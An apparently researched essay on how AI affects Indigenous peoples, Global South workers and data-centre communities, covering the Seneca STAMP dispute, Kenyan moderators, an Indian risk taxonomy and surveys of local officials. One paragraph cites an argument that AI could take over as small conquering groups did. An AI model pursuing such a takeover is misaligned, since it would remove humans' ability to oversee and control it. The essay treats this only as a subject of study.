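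A database can have this effect even if the software matches every face equally well. If police photograph one group at protests and checkpoints more often than others, that group will make up more of the watch list, and its members will be stopped more often. Sangma reports no wrongful match or arrest in Manipur and bases her argument on the authorities' past conduct there.

The evidence from child protection is more direct. Green Network Asia cites studies that found AI systems in Australia and New Zealand tend to refer Indigenous children to child protection services more than necessary. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families as a matter of policy. Aboriginal families have reason to see the excess referrals, which an AI ethics researcher might call a biased error rate, as a return to that policy.

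Wiikwemkoong has also bought drones and a network of surveillance cameras for public safety. Under data sovereignty, the community's own government decides whether to use surveillance, and residents who dislike the cameras have to raise their objections with the chief and council.

### The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the STAMP site

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation's territory in western New York includes old-growth forest where its citizens hunt and gather medicinal plants. A 1,250-acre industrial park known as STAMP lies beside the territory. Data Center Dynamics' *Stream proposes large data center in Genesee County, New York* dates the first proposal for the park to 2009. The local development agency wanted to attract manufacturers, especially chip makers, but few came.

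In early 2025 the developer Stream Data Centers proposed to build there. The agency approved the project in March over the Nation's objections, with $472 million in tax breaks. That comes to $3.9 million for each job, according to Investigative Post's *Tonawanda Senecas, Sierra Club sue over STAMP data center* (2025). The agency needed the deal because Stream had agreed to pay upfront for an unfinished electricity substation.

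In July the Nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the agency over its environmental review. In September the agency's board voted unanimously to withdraw the review (BTPM, 2025). The Nation and the Sierra Club declared victory and dropped the case, but kept the right to sue again. Stream cancelled the plan and returned in December with a much larger one. Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025) compares the two plans.

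| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 900,000 square feet | 2.2 million square feet |
| Power | 250 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Water per day | 10,000 gallons | 20,000 gallons |
| Permanent jobs | 122 | 120 |

The second plan would use 83 percent of the park's electricity and provide about one job for every four megawatts. A vacuum-pump maker at the same site expects to employ 600 people using seven megawatts.

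Twenty thousand gallons of water a day is only about as much as 70 American households use. The Nation worries less about water use, a common complaint about data centres, than about noise and light at all hours and stormwater running off the site into its creek. "Animals are sensitive to it and we're sensitive to it as well," said Grandell Logan, the Nation's spokesperson. Measuring only the water that AI uses would leave out most of the harm the Nation fears.

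The agency's case is mainly financial. It could earn more than $100 million in fees, and Orleans Hub's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers 'generational revenue' for Genesee County* reports that the agency also expects jobs and business for a neighbouring county. The Nation can comment and go to court, but the agency decides on land sales and subsidies, and it would profit from approving them.

In July 2026, more than 30 state legislators signed a letter asking New York's environmental department to withhold permits for the project until environmental and cultural reviews were complete, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The next day, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on large data centres. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), one of her staff said they expected the order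 to affect any project that still needed a discretionary permit from the department.

The developer is still pursuing the project. WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026) reports that Plug Power, a hydrogen company, agreed that same week to sell Stream land at the park for $142 million. Stream had already committed more than $21 million, and the companies have until 31 March 2027 to complete the sale.

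On 11 November 2026, the 232nd anniversary of the Treaty of Canandaigua, the Nation's Council of Chiefs asked Hochul to stop the data centre permanently. In the treaty, the United States recognised the "free use and enjoyment" of the lands of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy that includes the Seneca. In their statement, which appears in Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026), the chiefs wrote that opponents had given more than 17 hours of testimony and 3,500 written comments. Opponents had delayed the project, but the agency had not yet voted on it.

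Other Indigenous governments have made their own decisions. Ironcloud (2026) reports in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back* that the Seminole Nation in Oklahoma passed a moratorium in March 2026, four months before Hochul's. Rickert (2026) reports in *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* that the tribe's council cited health, water, air, energy and cultural resources in its opposition. But Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) notes that some tribes are welcoming data centres, while others have paused them to study the effects. Tribal governments have an interest in making this decision themselves, whether or not they want data centres.

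### Worlds that have already ended

Some Indigenous thinkers respond to warnings about the end of the world by saying their peoples have already been through one. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, made this argument about climate change in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018). Whyte argues that a people's way of life depends on its relationships with particular plants, animals and places, and that colonial governments broke many of these relationships by taking land and moving people off it. Some Indigenous people therefore already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Stories that place the catastrophe in the future leave this out, and often cast the descendants of settlers as the heroes who prevent it.

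Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived in the Americas before Europeans arrived, and that about 90 percent of them died over the following century, many in epidemics.

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury criticised end-of-the-world stories more broadly in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020). They argued that many white Western writers who fear for "humanity" are really afraid of losing a social order that serves people like themselves. As an alternative, they pointed to Black, Indigenous and other futurist writers who imagine people making new worlds during and after catastrophe.

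These arguments challenge the idea of existential risk. Bostrom's category of "endurable" disasters would include the destruction of every Indigenous nation in the Americas if the rest of humanity recovered. This label has consequences if funders and officials put existential risks first, even though a defender could answer that it is only a label.

Catastrophes of this kind have already happened to many peoples, which undermines the claim that one would be unprecedented. Some of them rebuilt their institutions and are reviving their languages, and anyone who studies how societies recover from collapse could learn from them.

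In a later essay, *Against Crisis Epistemology*, Whyte warns that people who believe they face a new and urgent crisis find it easier to override others' consent, and objects to climate projects that harm Indigenous peoples in this way. Similarly, a government that thinks it has to build superintelligence before a rival does might treat a treaty as an obstacle to new power lines and data centres. The warning applies much less to people who want to stop frontier development, since a pause doesn't require anyone's land.

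One reply is that a past catastrophe is a reason to prevent another, and that after a human extinction nobody would be left to revive Indigenous languages. Indigenous peoples' history may also make the danger more believable. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that small groups of Europeans gained power over much larger societies, and argued that AI might not need overwhelming superiority to do the same. The comparison is imperfect, because disease and local allies contributed greatly to the conquests of Mexico and Peru. But Kokotajlo treats colonisation as a serious precedent, which is close to what Whyte asks for.

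The reply is sound, but it leaves open who decides what Indigenous peoples should give up for the sake of prevention.

Sangma takes the warnings about AI's existential threats seriously but also objects to how industry leaders treat Indigenous people in discussions of AI. Writing for Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, Sangma describes the fears in a 2023 statement about these threats as "well founded" and concludes that AI could leave people "outsmarted out of existence" if they are not vigilant. Sangma also writes that the few Indigenous delegates at meetings with technology companies often leave feeling that industry leaders have "patted" them "on the head".

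Cultural Survival itself later denied, in its call to action for August 2025, that AI is intelligent, and said that data centres' energy use would make it impossible to reach climate goals. The climate claim is exaggerated, since data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, although their share is growing. The denial that AI is intelligent is hard to reconcile with Sangma's essay, because a system without intelligence couldn't outsmart anyone.

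### Whether extinction risk pushed these concerns aside

AI ethics had largely left Indigenous peoples out before it had much competition from AI safety, as theories of coloniality would predict. Whaanga's 2020 essay examined codes and declarations on AI from the preceding years, when extinction risk was still a marginal subject for most governments. These texts dealt with fairness, privacy, shared benefits and limits on machines that could hurt or deceive people, but Whaanga found that, apart from one Australian report, they rarely discussed Indigenous rights. If extinction risk displaced Indigenous concerns about AI, those concerns should have received more attention before it became prominent.

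RealKM's *AI affects everyone including Indigenous people* (2024) says the AI industry and governments have "largely ignored Indigenous people" in developing and regulating AI.

The individual disputes also have older causes. India's law on "disturbed areas" dates from 1958. In the 1960s the US government built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land despite the Treaty of Canandaigua. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation opposed the STAMP park itself as well as the data centre. AI made that existing conflict worse because a remote site with hundreds of megawatts of power suddenly became valuable.

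Indigenous concerns about AI gained attention at the United Nations during the same years as extinction risk. In 2025 the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) drafted a recommendation on AI for UN agencies, and that August the UN devoted its annual day for Indigenous peoples to AI (UN DESA, *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025*, 2025).

The forum returned to AI in April 2026, when Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, an Mbororo leader from Chad, presented a study of it. ICT's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge* describes data sovereignty as a critical issue for Indigenous leaders worldwide. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that AI can help communities detect deforestation, fires and illegal mining on their lands, but that experts told governments to prevent land-grabbing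 and the exploitation of water for data centres. The Expert Mechanism held its panel on AI in July.

This is evidence against the idea that attention to extinction risk leaves no room for Indigenous concerns, but it is limited because these UN bodies exist to discuss Indigenous rights and can only advise governments. Governments left Indigenous peoples out of the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

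If concern about extinction sidelined any policy on Indigenous peoples, it was probably UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which includes provisions on Indigenous languages and knowledge. Some governments might otherwise have done more to implement it. But they had done little with it in the two years before the Bletchley summit, so it isn't clear that Indigenous peoples lost anything as a result.

A government can fund both Indigenous-led AI research and AI safety work, as Canada did when it funded the Abundant Intelligences programme in 2023 and set up an AI safety institute the following year. Researchers could compare countries with and without such institutes to check whether Indigenous people gained grants and decision-making roles more slowly where governments took up extinction risk.

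## Reports from the Global South and from data-centre communities

Kyle Whyte argues that catastrophe has already reached some peoples. Singh and Vale make a similar argument about the Global South in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, saying that AI already endangers people there as gravely as superintelligence might one day endanger everyone. The AI Now Institute published the essay in a series of alternatives to the usual ways of talking about AI. Both writers were doctoral researchers at European universities, and their latest sources date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

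Singh and Vale, and later Kasirzadeh, object to treating every existential risk as a single catastrophic event. Singh and Vale add that the damage depends on how exposed people are and how well they can recover, so a shock that a rich country would survive could ruin a poor one.

Singh and Vale's first example is weapons that select targets with little or no human control, which they say Northern countries mostly use against people in the South. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters with weapons that had a "fire, forget, and find" capability, meaning they could search for a target after launch. The panel did not establish that one had killed anybody without a human decision, and some of the essay's evidence on civilian deaths concerns remotely piloted drones. Singh and Vale also expect chatbots and robots to take over much of the work that rich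 countries outsource, such as call-centre jobs in the Philippines. They expect AI to add to the electronic waste that poor countries take in.

Singh and Vale say these dangers are of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones people fear from superintelligence, but give no estimate of deaths to support the claim about magnitude. Their argument from Nick Bostrom's categories is stronger. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale think this should include escaping a rogue superintelligence in a way that brings ecological collapse and mass misery to the South. Bostrom could answer that people can sometimes remedy mass misery, in which case it would not qualify.

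### An Indian list of risks

Global South or decolonial perspectives were the main topic of only 42 of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted, so there are few studies to compare with this essay. One of the most detailed comes from India. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, drew up a list of 37 classes of AI safety risk in February 2026, the month New Delhi hosted the AI summit. They argue that lists from richer countries miss caste and assume good internet connections and high digital literacy. They built their own list from reported cases:

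1. They read research and news about AI risks in India, giving priority to shared public systems such as Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme.
2. They chose five fields in which risks came up often: lending, education, law, agriculture and healthcare. The first version concentrates on lending and education.
3. They listed the cases they had found in each field.
4. They decided whether each case was a safety risk or a wider social risk. It counted as a safety risk if a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce it.
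5. They grouped similar safety risks into narrow classes, and the classes into broader categories.
6. They identified what they needed to record about causes, namely when a risk arises, who is responsible and whether anyone intended the harm.
7. They merged the lists for separate fields into one.

A lending model can discriminate by caste without any data on caste. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans, most of which went to upper-caste people with city salaries. Two new applicants each earn 240,000 rupees a year, but one receives 20,000 every month and the other earns everything in the few months around harvest. Because the model has learned to associate steady pay with repayment, it treats the second applicant's income as erratic and refuses the loan. If seasonal work is more common among lower-caste applicants, the model will refuse more of them.

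Deleting names wouldn't solve this, because income patterns and neighbourhoods carry much of the same information. Many Indians already use initials to hide their caste, which also makes it harder for an auditor to check whom the model refused. By the study's definitions, the risk arises during development, the AI system causes it, and nobody intended it. It counts as a safety risk because the lender could retrain the model on more representative data.

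Aggarwal and colleagues exclude superintelligence that escapes human control, and systems that seize resources people need to survive, as "speculative in India's current deployment landscape". For the same reason, they exclude economy-wide job losses, and "digital colonialism" unless it causes an observable incident. They also exclude the deliberate use of autonomous weapons in war, because such weapons are working as designed. The Indian list therefore also omits much of what Singh and Vale call a present danger.

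The exclusions are not entirely consistent. Despite the stated limits, the list includes classes for unemployment and for dangerous capabilities, and the example for the latter is a hypothetical model that explains how to make harmful biological compounds. Some of the lending entries also read as scenarios rather than events, such as one about foreign hackers who slowly corrupt a lender's data. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that India has too few documented cases and that it is usually impossible to estimate how likely an AI harm is. A regulator can use their list to identify possible harms, but not to estimate how often they occur.

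Most of the team work at Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi. The EkStep Foundation, which Nandan Nilekani co-founded after leading the creation of Aadhaar, funded the work and employs one of the team. This may help explain why the work focuses on making public digital systems safer rather than on whether India should have built them. The first version of the list relied on documents, and the borrowers it is meant to protect have not yet had a say in it. The researchers plan to interview people affected, run village-level studies and collect reports by WhatsApp voice note.

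Aggarwal and colleagues also say that the risks they exclude "merit serious inquiry", and some researchers in the Global South already study them. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains Africans to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, has also published research on algorithmic discrimination in developing countries. For people like Abungu, having little part in the work on catastrophic risks is a bigger problem than the focus on them.

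### Content moderators in Nairobi

Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, supplied labour to OpenAI and Meta. For OpenAI, its workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. *Time* reported in January 2023 that they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama also did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. One moderator, a former university science teacher whom the article calls Wabe, recognised friends in the material after a few weeks.

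Former Facebook moderators brought two cases against Meta and its contractors. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) lists allegations including human trafficking, unfair dismissal, poor working conditions and union busting. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear a claim over the mass dismissal of moderators, but lost its appeal in 2024. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that about 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion. In April 2026 the employment court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026).

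The jobs were already disappearing when allAfrica reported the ruling. Eleven days earlier, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reported that Sama had failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama told its creditors in November that it was closing down and selling its assets, and that it cited the lawsuits. The lawsuits may well have contributed, but the loss of Meta's business presumably did too, and a failing company has a reason to blame the people suing it.

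The workers did much to put their treatment on the agenda. In 2023, 150 of them formed the African Content Moderators Union, which Computer Weekly says also represents data labellers. Mathenge describes in *Data Workers Organizing* how conditions at Sama led to the union. Kenyan labellers later organised separately as the Data Labelers Association, but Koebler still described them as underpaid in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* in March 2026.

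They describe the power of Meta and its contractors as the main obstacle. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. The article covers another case, in which the plaintiffs claim that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. One plaintiff is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him.

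Testimony and court records are good evidence that these workers suffered harm and that their employers did not act on their complaints. They can't show how common such treatment is among labellers worldwide, because people who sue are not a random sample. They also provide no evidence that fear of extinction caused the neglect. Governments left data workers out of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but the moderators' complaints about Sama began before those summits and before ChatGPT. The workers' pay did not improve much despite years of international press coverage, so more attention alone might not have helped them.

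### Saline Township

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre of about 1.4 gigawatts. At full power, the centre would use as much electricity as a million average American homes. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled, and California Insider's *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach* (2026) reports that the settlement let construction go ahead. The facility will serve OpenAI and Oracle.

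The Michigan Chamber, a business lobby, puts the investment at more than $7 billion in its *Data Centers in Michigan Report Overview* (2026). It expects 2,500 construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs and at least $11.8 million a year in local property tax. That is about one permanent job for every three megawatts, slightly more per megawatt than the plan next to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation.

Much of the dispute was about electricity bills. A utility may have to build power lines and plants to serve a very large new customer, and it recovers the cost over many years through its rates. If the customer pays too little or leaves early, households could have to pay the rest. Michigan's utility regulator can approve a contract *ex parte*, without considering outsiders' objections, if the utility shows that its plans won't affect what consumers pay. Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan,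 so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026) explains that critics worry about this process because the people best placed to dispute the utility's figures have no opportunity to do so.

The regulator approved the contracts for Saline in this way in December 2025. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, accused it of giving in to the utility's demand for a rushed process, according to Government Technology. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026) describes a study for the industry's Data Center Coalition that found no evidence that data centres had raised residential customers' costs. Even if that is correct, a much larger facility might still raise them. Another Michigan utility, Consumers Energy, took the risk seriously enough to ask for a separate class of rates for data centres, with guarantees of future power use, Michigan Public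 (2025) reported.

In OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026), a land-use specialist at a Virginia conservation group argues that only local government can really refuse a data centre. Saline's board refused one, but its decision did not survive a lawsuit. Governor Gretchen Whitmer called the resulting data centre the largest economic project in Michigan's history. The developer, the utility and the state wanted investment and computing power, and they had enough influence to overrule the board without needing to invoke extinction risk.

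Some other places have blocked data centres, which Saline could not do. Bridge Michigan counted at least 19 local governments in the state that had voted for or proposed a temporary halt to data-centre development. It reports that residents feared the loss of farmland, air and water pollution, and having to pay the bill if the AI boom collapsed, and that they also feared "the risks of AI". E&E News' *The tech industry’s political maze on AI data centers* lists Madison, Wisconsin, and Chandler, Arizona, among the cities rejecting data centres.

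### What local officials worry about

Earlier surveys of local elected officials in the United States found that 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54 percent did not feel well enough informed to do so. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, from 524 officials surveyed in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023.

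When the researchers asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, 83 percent of respondents expected more surveillance, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and 56 percent thought AI would make war between great powers more likely. About half said they didn't know or gave a neutral answer when asked about bias and discrimination, a central subject of AI ethics.

ChatGPT and the pause letter appeared between the two surveys, but the officials' expectations of these harms did not change significantly. This is a little more evidence against the distraction hypothesis. However, the researchers report no question about extinction, so we can't tell whether the officials had started to worry about it. Support for regulating AI did rise, especially among Republicans.

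Local officials soon had to make decisions about data centres. For *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched transcripts of nearly 150,000 local government meetings. The share that mentioned data centres rose from less than 1 percent in early 2023 to nearly 10 percent by spring 2026. In the 1,707 meetings about data centres, the most common topics were land use, electricity, infrastructure, utilities and water, each raised in roughly 25 to 40 percent of meetings.

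The public was much more hostile than officials. Positive remarks exceeded negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke, but negative remarks led by about 60 points where members of the public did most of the talking. Rauh and colleagues used a language model to sort the remarks, and it was only moderately good at identifying who was speaking. They also gave it no category for fear of AI itself, so the published topics would not show whether any residents had raised extinction risk.

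A newer survey suggests that many officials now share their residents' objections. CLOSUP, a University of Michigan centre, invites all 1,856 of Michigan's local governments to take part, according to DBusiness' *Survey* (2026). CLOSUP's *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey Homepage* (2026) reports that 72 percent answered between March and June 2026. The survey asked officials for their own view of a large data centre in or near their community, and for the majority view on their board or council and among their residents.

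| Whose view | Support | Neither | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official answering | 13% | 20% | 55% | 12% |
| Majority of the board or council | 7% | 11% | 65% | 17% |
| Majority of residents | 2% | 6% | 74% | 16% |

Only the first row records people's own opinions. Small townships also dominate the results, because each government counts equally regardless of population. In places with more than 30,000 people, 27 percent of officials were opposed and 28 percent were in favour. Across the state, 59 percent of officials told CLOSUP that strict regulation of data centres should be a very high priority.

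Officials have different worries about AI as a tool in their own offices. In *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) heard from 35 people, mostly senior staff of small governments in Pennsylvania, who mentioned privacy, the loss of human contact, bias and legal exposure. Most had no policy on generative AI, although two-thirds used it at least monthly. The sample is small and self-selected, but American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024) reports similar concerns about security, privacy and a lack of skills from a 2024 survey of more than 200 local government IT executives.

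Officials who want help may get it from the industry. The United States Conference of Mayors published its *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026) after running a year of AI workshops with Google. Google also builds data centres, and in May 2026 a Michigan township granted it a tax break worth an estimated $124 million. Mayors could learn a lot from Google about using AI, but they might hear less about when to refuse a data centre.

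### Two alarms in the same year

Opposition to data centres became a national political force at the same time as alarm about extinction. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports a March 2026 Gallup survey in which about seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found 61 percent opposed in June and July, up 12 points in four months.

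In a poll reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), about 40 percent of respondents supported data centres in their area and 32 percent opposed them. These results may differ from Gallup's partly because Gallup asked about *AI* data centres. In the poll Axios reported, worries about a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices.

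In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centres rose while the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years stayed at about 39 percent. The rise in opposition therefore did not simply reflect a growing fear of AI. The survey ended before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, so it can't show how the surge of alarm about extinction affected local opposition. But candidates and committees were still fighting over data centres in the November midterms, and Lichtenberg suggested that anger about them had made the public more willing to listen to Coxon.

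If so, the two concerns helped each other, at least in the United States, but this did little for Sama's former workers. Residents who dislike a data centre can vote out the board that approved it, while a moderator in Nairobi has no vote in the country where Meta is based and had to spend years establishing that a Kenyan court could hear the case.
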